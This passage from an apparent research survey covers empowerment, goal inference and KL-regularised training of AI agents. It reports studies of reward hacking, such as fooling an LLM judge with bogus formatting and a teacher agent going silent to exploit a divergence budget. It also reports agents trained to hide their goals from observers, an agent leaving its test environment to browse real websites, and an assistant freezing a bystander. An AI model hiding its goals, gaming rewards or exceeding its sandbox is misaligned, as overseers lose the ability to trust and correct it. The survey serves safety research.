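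The error can also go the other way. Suppose a backup generator lowers the risk in a stormy year from 3% to 1% and makes no difference in a calm one. If an agent turns the generator on in every stormy year and never in a calm one, the risk is 1% every year. Its actions carry no information about blackouts, although they prevent half of those that would otherwise happen. If an experimenter set the generator by tossing a coin, the risk would be 1% with it on and 2% with it off, which gives a causal flow of about 0.0012 bits.

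Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as the greatest *potential* causal flow from an agent's actions to its sensors. They calculate it assuming the agent can act freely, rather than only as it usually does. An agent therefore has empowerment over blackouts through the generator but not through the flag.

Experimenters often measure effective empowerment, which is easier to measure. It is the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow, given the starting state. If the starting state includes the weather, storms cannot create a false link between the flag and the blackouts. But the measure depends on the agent's habits. The agent that always turns on the generator in a storm has zero effective empowerment, because the weather determines its action. An agent that could shut down the grid but never does would also score zero. Effective empowerment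 is therefore a weaker guide than empowerment to what an agent might do if it changed its behaviour.

### Measuring the influence of language model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures effective empowerment in agents that run on large language models, without rewarding or penalising it. Counting states doesn't work well for these agents because they read and write ordinary text, and two differently worded descriptions of the same position would count as two states.

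The EELMA method converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then learns to pick out what the agent actually saw later from decoys taken from other runs. It does this twice, first using only what the agent sees now, then also using the agent's next action. If adding the action makes the real observation much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence.

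Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on two puzzles for which they could calculate effective empowerment directly: a small grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between rods. EELMA ranked the states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When a language model reworded the descriptions on the grid, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

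Song and colleagues hoped that effective empowerment would indicate an agent's general ability without anyone having to write tasks for it. On the puzzles, effective empowerment rose and fell with the agents' rewards. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. In three of its four domains, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. When they pooled their WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39, though still higher than for simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visited.

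The exceptions are more informative for measuring influence. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a copy of the discussion site Reddit but had high effective empowerment. In 40% of those runs, it had left the test environment and was browsing external websites, such as the real Reddit. The high score is an error if the goal is to measure ability, since the browsing did nothing for the task, but it is correct if the goal is to detect when an agent reaches further than it should.

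Another exception resembles the person with the notebook. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family passed only 3% to 7% of customer service tasks in a simulated shop, and the smaller models scored higher on empowerment than the larger ones. The smaller models were inventing invalid commands, and different commands produced different error messages. Their actions therefore carried plenty of information about what they would see next, but they controlled little beyond the text of those messages.

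Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access. They changed an online shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid ones scored −0.094. Real mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows the error in the approximation. Most of the evidence comes from the password, where valid entries scored 0.154 and invalid ones −0.112. For usernames, the difference was not statistically significant.

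A monitor could use this result, because EELMA had no prior information that logging in was important. But about a quarter of a bit is small for gaining control of an entire shop, and something trivial could produce the same number. Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options aren't always better, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a negotiation than several poor ones. They also note that empowerment leaves out indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe or decide.

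### Whose influence should grow?

An earlier line of work rewarded agents for influencing other agents. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues calculated this extra reward by having each agent simulate actions it could have taken instead and predict how the others would have responded to each. This is closer to causal flow than to correlation, because it depends on what would have followed from a different action. The agents played social dilemmas, games in which agents can do well for themselves at the group's expense.

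The agents with the influence reward got more reward as a group than strong comparison agents, some of which often failed to learn at all. In a second experiment, the influence reward trained agents to use a communication channel, and in a third, each agent learned its own model of the others. These results show that influence can help agents coordinate in games that reward coordination, but it could still be harmful, since an agent that manipulates others also influences them.

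Safety researchers have more often considered the empowerment of people. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cites experiments in which an agent became helpful when it maximised a human's empowerment and behaved like an adversary when it minimised it. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't have to work out what the person wants, because it tries to leave them able to do many things.

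In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) rewarded an assistant for one simulated user's effective empowerment and measured how this affected the effective empowerment of a bystander who was not part of the assistant's objective. All three moved around a five-by-five grid containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which reappeared somewhere else once they reached it. The assistant could move boxes to clear a path or block one.

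Yang and colleagues calculated empowerment over three steps and added it up over each run. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They also trained a second kind of assistant that inferred the user's current goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, out of 100 random layouts per row.

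| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference when the assistant could only reach nearby boxes, but a large one for the more capable assistants. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may have removed the reason to freeze anyone.

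Some of the harm was less deliberate. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Leaving the box alone would have had no effect compared with an assistant that did nothing. The percentages count every loss, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lost control, not how much.

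Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They generated 110 layouts, and the original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This share is much higher than in the main experiment, so the two sets of layouts are not directly comparable. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

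The sum gave both people equal weight, so a bit of control counted the same whether it let someone choose between two similar squares or decided whether they could reach their goal. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whose empowerment should come first. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each one could take, which may be unrealistic outside a grid.

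## What do an agent's actions tell an observer about its goals and its surroundings?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. An observer can also infer from the actions either the agent's goal or the surroundings that made them sensible. For instance, a blindfolded passenger can work out where the bends are by noticing when a good driver brakes.

### What the best policy reveals

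Harwood and colleagues proved that the best policy carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. This result depends on a symmetry. For example, a power grid might have three states (normal, strained and blacked out) and an operator with two actions (hold and reroute). Each pair of state and action has a list of three probabilities, one for each possible next state, so six lists describe the whole environment. An observer who knows nothing about the environment treats every possible set of lists as equally likely.

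In some environments, "always hold" is the best of the eight possible policies. In any of these, swapping the two lists for the strained state makes rerouting do what holding used to do. The policy "reroute under strain, otherwise hold" then moves the grid through its states exactly as "always hold" did before, so it becomes the best policy. Swapping the lists again restores the original environment, so the environments that favour one policy match up one to one with those that favour the other. The swap only exchanges numbers, so both groups take up the same share of the possible environments. The same argument works for any two policies, so each of the eight is best in one eighth of the possible environments.

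Exact ties could make this count wrong, but Harwood and colleagues prove that they almost never happen unless the reward is the same in every state. The best policy therefore carries 3 bits, one for each state in which the operator had to choose correctly.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, has no memory, never acts at random and follows an exactly optimal policy. The reward must depend only on the states the agent visits, so the theorem does not cover a goal such as "reroute twice, then hold". Under these conditions, the theorem holds whether the agent maximises its total reward over several steps, a discounted total or a long-run average.

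An observer who already knows something learns at most n log m, because the information equals the observer's uncertainty about which policy is best. Someone who is already 90% sure of the right action in each of the three states, independently, learns only 1.4 bits, and an engineer who knows the grid perfectly learns nothing. The information also depends on how the states are described. Adding a village lamp that can be on or off doubles the number of states to six, so an observer with no prior knowledge then learns 6 bits.

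The figure does not depend on what the agent wants. An operator that keeps the power on for as long as possible, a saboteur that keeps it off for as long as possible, and an agent that only slightly prefers one state to the other each carry 3 bits. Because the theorem gives the same answer for every reward that varies at all, it cannot measure how much the agent's success matters.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

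An agent that can pursue many goals reveals much more than an agent with one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept a goal as an instruction. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth d is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate every transition probability p in the environment from the agent's choices, with

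error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often rerouting a strained grid causes a blackout. The agent must reroute the strained grid 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two targets, "at most k blackouts" or "more than k". The observer only has to watch that first action, not the 100 attempts, and repeats the offer for different values of k. If the agent picks "more than 1" when k is 1 and "at most 2" when k is 2, its choices show that the risk is close to 2%.

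Each attempt counts as two sub-goals (reach the state and act, then get the result), and the opening choice adds one, so this bet has a depth of 201. For a perfect agent and a true risk of 2%, the formula limits the error to 1.4 percentage points. If the agent is only half as successful as the best one, the limit rises to 2 points. Long bets therefore reveal a lot even when the agent often fails.

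The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. An error of 1.4 percentage points is large compared with a risk of 2%, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take a depth of about 39,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with limited depth, need not have learned every low-probability transition. The transitions it has not learned may include the ones that matter most. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, so it does not cover permanent catastrophes.

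Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records made the agents competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d, consistent with the formula.

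Richens and colleagues prove, however, that the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the next step puts no limits on any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. The n log m theorem covers one-step rewards as long as the agent could start in any state. The two results are consistent because an observer who learns that holding is more likely than rerouting to keep the power on has gained information, even though each action's chance of doing so could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

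Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that acting at random cannot hide what an agent has learned, provided that δ is below one half. Some such condition is necessary because an agent that chose its bets by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only a low average failure rate, which is closer to what the experiment found.

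Hidden states remain a difficulty. Nayebi points out that if an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour on every goal of limited depth. A good agent must still remember enough to make the predictions its goals test, but it need not track distinctions that those goals never test. Cifuentes recovers a model under partial observability, though Nayebi describes that result as limited to goals that are themselves fully observed.

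Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model. These results do not prove that the agent consults the model when it acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a similar warning about an earlier theorem on causal models, and adds that the theorem's extraction method relies on unlimited exact queries.

A recovered model could still help someone measure impact. Richens and colleagues suggest using such models to check plans in settings that people don't understand well enough to model themselves. If choosing an action in the model corresponds to intervening in the world, the model gives a forecast for each action, and an observer could compare the forecast for rerouting with the forecast for holding. Armstrong wanted the agent to make this comparison by estimating both probabilities and then subtracting. Nayebi proves that these forecasts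 do not generally show how the outcome of one action relates to what the other would have produced in the same history. An observer could therefore calculate that a hurricane is as likely to hit any given stretch of coast under one action as under the other, but not how often the choice of action would change where it lands.

### Penalising attention to the surroundings

Mutual information between states and actions, I(A;S), measures how much an agent varies its behaviour with its circumstances. The n log m figure concerns how the environment works rather than what state it is in. If "always hold" is the best policy for the grid, learning this gives an ignorant observer 3 bits about the environment, but I(A;S) is zero because the operator does the same thing in every state.

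Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, use this quantity as a penalty. Their agent maximises

expected reward − β I(A;S)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The formula has the same shape as U = u − μR, but its purpose is to model people and animals, whose attention and memory are limited. The agent keeps a running average of how often it takes each action, and pays whenever it takes an action that is more likely in the current state than in general. Suppose an operator reroutes whenever the grid is strained, which is 10% of the time, and never otherwise. Each rerouting then costs β × log(1/0.1), or 3.3β if we measure in bits. Holding is usual, so it costs only 0.15β each time, and the average cost is 0.47β.

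Wu and Sims tested the penalty in two small grid worlds, one where the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it and one where it walks beside a cliff. Agents with a higher β had simpler policies and earned less reward. They still used the most information about their position when they were near the hazards and the goal, where precise control mattered most.

In another test, the layout changed every 100 episodes, and each agent faced 20 layouts in turn. A higher β reduced the drop in performance after each change, because the agent had adapted less closely to the previous layout. It also lowered the reward the agent eventually earned in each layout. At the highest values of β, performance sometimes improved after a change, but Wu and Sims attribute this to slow learning rather than to skills that carried over. They present the work as a framework and have not fitted it to human data.

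I(A;S) would work badly as a penalty for impact, because an action can have a large effect without depending on the agent's surroundings. An agent that sends a shutdown command to the power grid every minute, whatever is happening, has an I(A;S) of zero. Ignoring the surroundings can even make damage more likely, because an agent often has to notice something to avoid causing damage. In Wu and Sims's grid worlds, falling into a hole reduced the agent's reward, so the agent had a reason to use information about where the holes were, despite the penalty for using it. An agent whose reward left out blackouts would have no similar reason to check whether its next action might cause one.

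### Showing and hiding goals

Richens and colleagues write that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can help to determine the third. Planning uses the environment and the goal to find a policy. Their own method uses the policy and the goals to find the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment and the policy to try to find the goal.

An observer who knows only the policy may learn nothing about the goal. In the three-state grid, each policy is best in one eighth of the possible environments, whether the agent wants to keep the lights on or to cause blackouts. If the observer knows nothing about how the grid works, every policy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two goals. An observer who knows that a particular command cuts the power can easily tell the goals apart.

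Strouse and colleagues assume that the observer can learn how to interpret behaviour, and they train an agent to make this easier or harder. Their agent, Alice, maximises the objective described earlier,

expected reward + β I(A;G|S)

so a positive β leads her to reveal her goal, G, to Bob, who is watching, and a negative β leads her to hide it. She trains alone and has no model of Bob. Earlier methods needed a model of the observer or practice with one, and Strouse and colleagues wanted an alternative for settings where such practice would be expensive or dangerous.

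They also tried I(S;G), the information that Alice's position gives about her goal. This suits an observer who can see where a robot is but not the forces it applies to its joints. It is harder to train with, because Alice has to count how often she visits each position under each goal.

The first game takes place on a five-by-five grid. The goal is equally likely to be the top left or top right corner. Alice earns 1 point for reaching the correct corner and loses 1 for reaching the wrong one. With a positive β, she signals her goal with her first move, mostly by heading left or right. With a negative β, she goes up as far as she can before turning. If she starts in the middle of the bottom row, Bob would learn nothing until the fifth of her six moves.

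Strouse and colleagues then trained Bob to follow Alice, using five Alices for each setting and keeping the best of ten Bobs for each. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. With no information term, his results fell in between, but closer to those for sharing. Hiding the goal didn't lengthen Alice's path in this game, because going up first is just as short as going sideways first.

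In the second game, Alice had to give up some reward to keep her goal secret for longer. Her two possible goals were doors, each with its own key, but she could also make a detour to fetch a master key that opened both. She was trained before she ever met Bob. With no information term, or a positive one, she never took the detour, and Bob beat or tied with her almost every time. With a negative β, she learned to take it about half the time, and Bob beat or tied with her in much less than half of the episodes.

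Strouse and colleagues suggest that training agents to share their intentions could make the agents easier for people to understand, particularly when an agent's reward differs from what its designer wanted. The benefit depends on which goals the designers include in G. An agent could signal "left corner" or "right corner" perfectly while also pursuing a goal that is not in G, and it would still get the highest score under the formula.

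A developer could also accidentally encourage an agent to hide its goal. Strouse and colleagues point to Distral, a 2017 method that keeps an agent's behaviour under each goal close to a shared base policy, so that what it learns for one goal helps with the others. This is similar to their own method with a negative β. They note the possible link between sharing skills across goals and hiding goals but do not test it.

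### The measures side by side

The earlier backup generator example shows how these quantities differ from impact. Half of all years are stormy, and running the generator lowers the blackout risk in those years from 3% to 1%, the same as in a calm year. Suppose each agent in the table has one of two equally likely goals, and only the agent with the lamp acts differently depending on its goal.

| What the agent does | Information between actions and weather (bits) | Information between actions and goal (bits) | Average yearly blackout risk |
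|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the generator in stormy years only | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Runs the generator every year | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Lights a red or green lamp, depending on its goal | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| Shuts down the grid every year | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The weather column measures how much the agent adjusts to conditions, and the goal column measures how much its behaviour reveals about its purpose. The n log m figure measures what an ignorant observer could learn about the environment from the best policy, so with the same states and actions it would be the same for any purpose. None of these quantities compares the grid with the agent to the grid without it, so an agent that does nothing and one that blacks out the country every year have the same scores.

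## What happens when training penalises departures from a reference policy?

Developers of language models already train them with an information penalty. They begin with a model that has learned to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to make its responses earn more reward. The reward can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either source can be wrong, and a model may learn to exploit the errors, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, developers penalise the model for departing from the one they started with, which serves as the reference policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same standard objective for both kinds of reward:

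expected reward − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives each response, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β is the weight of the penalty. The formula has the same form as U = u − μR, but its baseline is a model that acts in a familiar way, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein used an agent that was off.

### Telling the two models apart

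Suppose an observer reads a response without knowing whether the trained model π or the reference model π_ref wrote it. The likelihood ratio is π(response) / π_ref(response). Because KL divergence is an average weight of evidence, the penalty is the evidence the observer can expect to gain for the trained model when the trained model wrote the response. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes its own version of the penalty this way. Its agent also receives observations from its surroundings, so the paper uses the observations that make the expected evidence greatest.

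A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the evidence from successive tokens adds up. If 500 tokens give an average of 0.01 bits each, the whole response gives 5 bits, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 32.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of each response y, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is

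π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as Bayes' theorem, with the reference policy as the prior. In Turing's terms, the odds between two responses start at the reference model's odds, and training multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in reward.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a frank answer 1,000 times as often as a flattering one, but the reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the frank one by e², or about 7.4, so the frank answer remains 135 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the flattering answer becomes 22 times as likely. A response that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

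### What a few nats can buy

Developers can also raise the reward without any further training, by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. To find the divergence, rank all possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n falls at rank u with a density of n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the likelihood ratio, and the average of its logarithm is

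log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit. The true figure can be lower because responses may repeat. For example, if a model always gives the same response, choosing among 1,000 copies changes nothing, so the true figure is zero.

Suppose a language model operates a power grid, and the reference model would shut the grid down in one episode out of a million. A trained model that always shuts it down has a divergence of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits (13.8 nats). Over an episode of 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.002 bits per token. The divergence is much smaller if the trained model shuts the grid down in only some episodes. If it does so 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as the reference model, the divergence is 0.12 bits. At 10%, it is 1.5 bits.

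Capping divergence therefore limits how likely a rare disaster can become, but the cap has to be tight. If developers allowed 1 nat of divergence over the whole episode, the trained model could still shut down the grid in nearly 10% of episodes. With 10 nats, it could do so in about 76%.

### More reward, then worse results

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how response quality changes as a model moves away from its reference. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked the gold score.

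The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best of n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and the starting score is zero. On the best-of-n curve, the score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements used instead of the gold score.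 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

These results support keeping a model near its reference but give less support to the penalty itself. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings.

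They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a given number of nats of divergence does not correspond to a fixed amount of optimisation. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a very small change in the right place can substantially alter the model's behaviour within a small divergence budget.

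### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the penalty can work when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They treat the reward as utility, which is what people want, plus an error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

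Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that the reference model produces an error above 1,000 only once in a billion responses. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, each of these changes would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

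Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while its divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. If utility is light-tailed, people gain almost nothing from such a policy, because it behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit.

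They examined two open reward models to see which case applied. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that used the best sequence from their search 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed larger errors.

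Light tails don't explain why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility were not independent in those experiments, because the responses that a proxy overrates may also be worse than average. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed problem, which is another reason for Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that u be bounded. But a bound can also create errors. For example, a trading system with a limit on its reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

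### Paying once for a new habit

The reference model is usually an imitation of people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to an imitation does not keep an agent close to the people it imitates. Suppose human operators would never shut down the grid, but the imitation assigns a small probability to a shutdown because it cannot rule one out. An agent with the same probabilities as the imitation has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the operators.

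The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the operators behave and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts actions that maximise the agent's reward. Past records can't distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits of program, the imitator gives the variant at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises its reward is therefore penalised by at most 100 bits in total, however long it continues, which is at most 0.0001 bits per action over a million actions.

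More training data leaves fewer events that would be new, but something simple and new can always occur later. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly, so the safe limit on divergence can hardly rise as the data accumulates. No real system can run this ideal imitator, so they tested part of the argument on a language model.

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, who was played by the open language model Mixtral. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy. They first tried the usual penalty on each token, but the agent either found a high-reward strategy and then ignored the penalty, or failed to learn at all. They therefore set a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total departure from the reference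 policy over a 256-token conversation.

When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by up to 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral predicted silence, so continuing used very little. The teacher also used some nats once to change from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it achieved the same result less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

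Lengthening the conversation under a fixed total budget did not make empty replies less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made them more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence, since the average per token can look tiny after a model has permanently changed its behaviour. The experiment confirms that an agent can use some of its divergence budget to switch to a simple pattern and then continue it with almost no further divergence. It does not show that real models will seize control in new situations, and the silent teacher did little harm.

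The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns. If three plausible models give a shutdown probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, the reference assigns it zero, and any chance of the agent choosing it would incur an infinite penalty. The reference's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the agent's divergence from the pessimistic reference is at least as great as its divergence from the trusted people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference for a language model.

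Cohen and colleagues also show why KL divergence is still better than total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities in two forecasts. A limit of 0.01 on total variation would let the agent shut down the grid in 1% of episodes even if the reference would never do so, while any finite limit on KL divergence would rule this out.

### Penalising the states an agent reaches

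Small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a program that controls insulin for simulated patients with diabetes. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learns to give slightly less each time. The doses stay close to those of the reference policy, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

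Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ² (the expected likelihood ratio minus 1), which is much larger than KL divergence when an agent often does something the reference policy rarely does. If the model shuts down the grid in 1% of episodes and the reference does so in one in a million, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats and χ² is about 100. If the model always shuts it down, they are 13.8 nats and about a million.

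Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where the gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² of 6.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the lower limit is −1.25 and the guarantee disappears. The same formula tells designers how heavily to penalise √χ², but they need an estimate of r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

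Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training another network to distinguish which policy produced a given state and action. The network's output approximates the log-likelihood ratio, so the network serves as the observer. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, where higher is better.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
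|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the worst results, but only the penalty on states and actions clearly improved on the reference in the pandemic and glucose tests. For glucose control, penalising states mattered more than the choice of divergence, as a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. In the grid world, the same KL penalty scored only 6.86, so most of the improvement there came from χ². These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which designers could not select this way without the true reward.

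Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a chatbot, whose true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. They didn't need a separate penalty on states, because each test consisted of one prompt and one response. They expected the distinction between penalising states and penalising actions to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

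Developers now differ on whether to use a KL penalty to discourage departures from the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes the penalty, but that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without the penalty on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The Kimi team kept the penalty to make training more stable.

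Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest why the source of the reward matters. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. A rule checked the answers in one version, and a language model judged them in the other. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
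| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a rule scored the responses, the penalty made the smaller model learn less and hardly affected the larger one. The larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty when a judge scored the responses instead. Ackermann and colleagues saw the smaller model produce responses full of unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, which fooled the judge.

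They achieved higher accuracy in all four cases by instead penalising how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where they expect more of the errors to lie, without requiring the model to stay near its reference. Training could still lead the model to a broad region of wrong answers with high scores.

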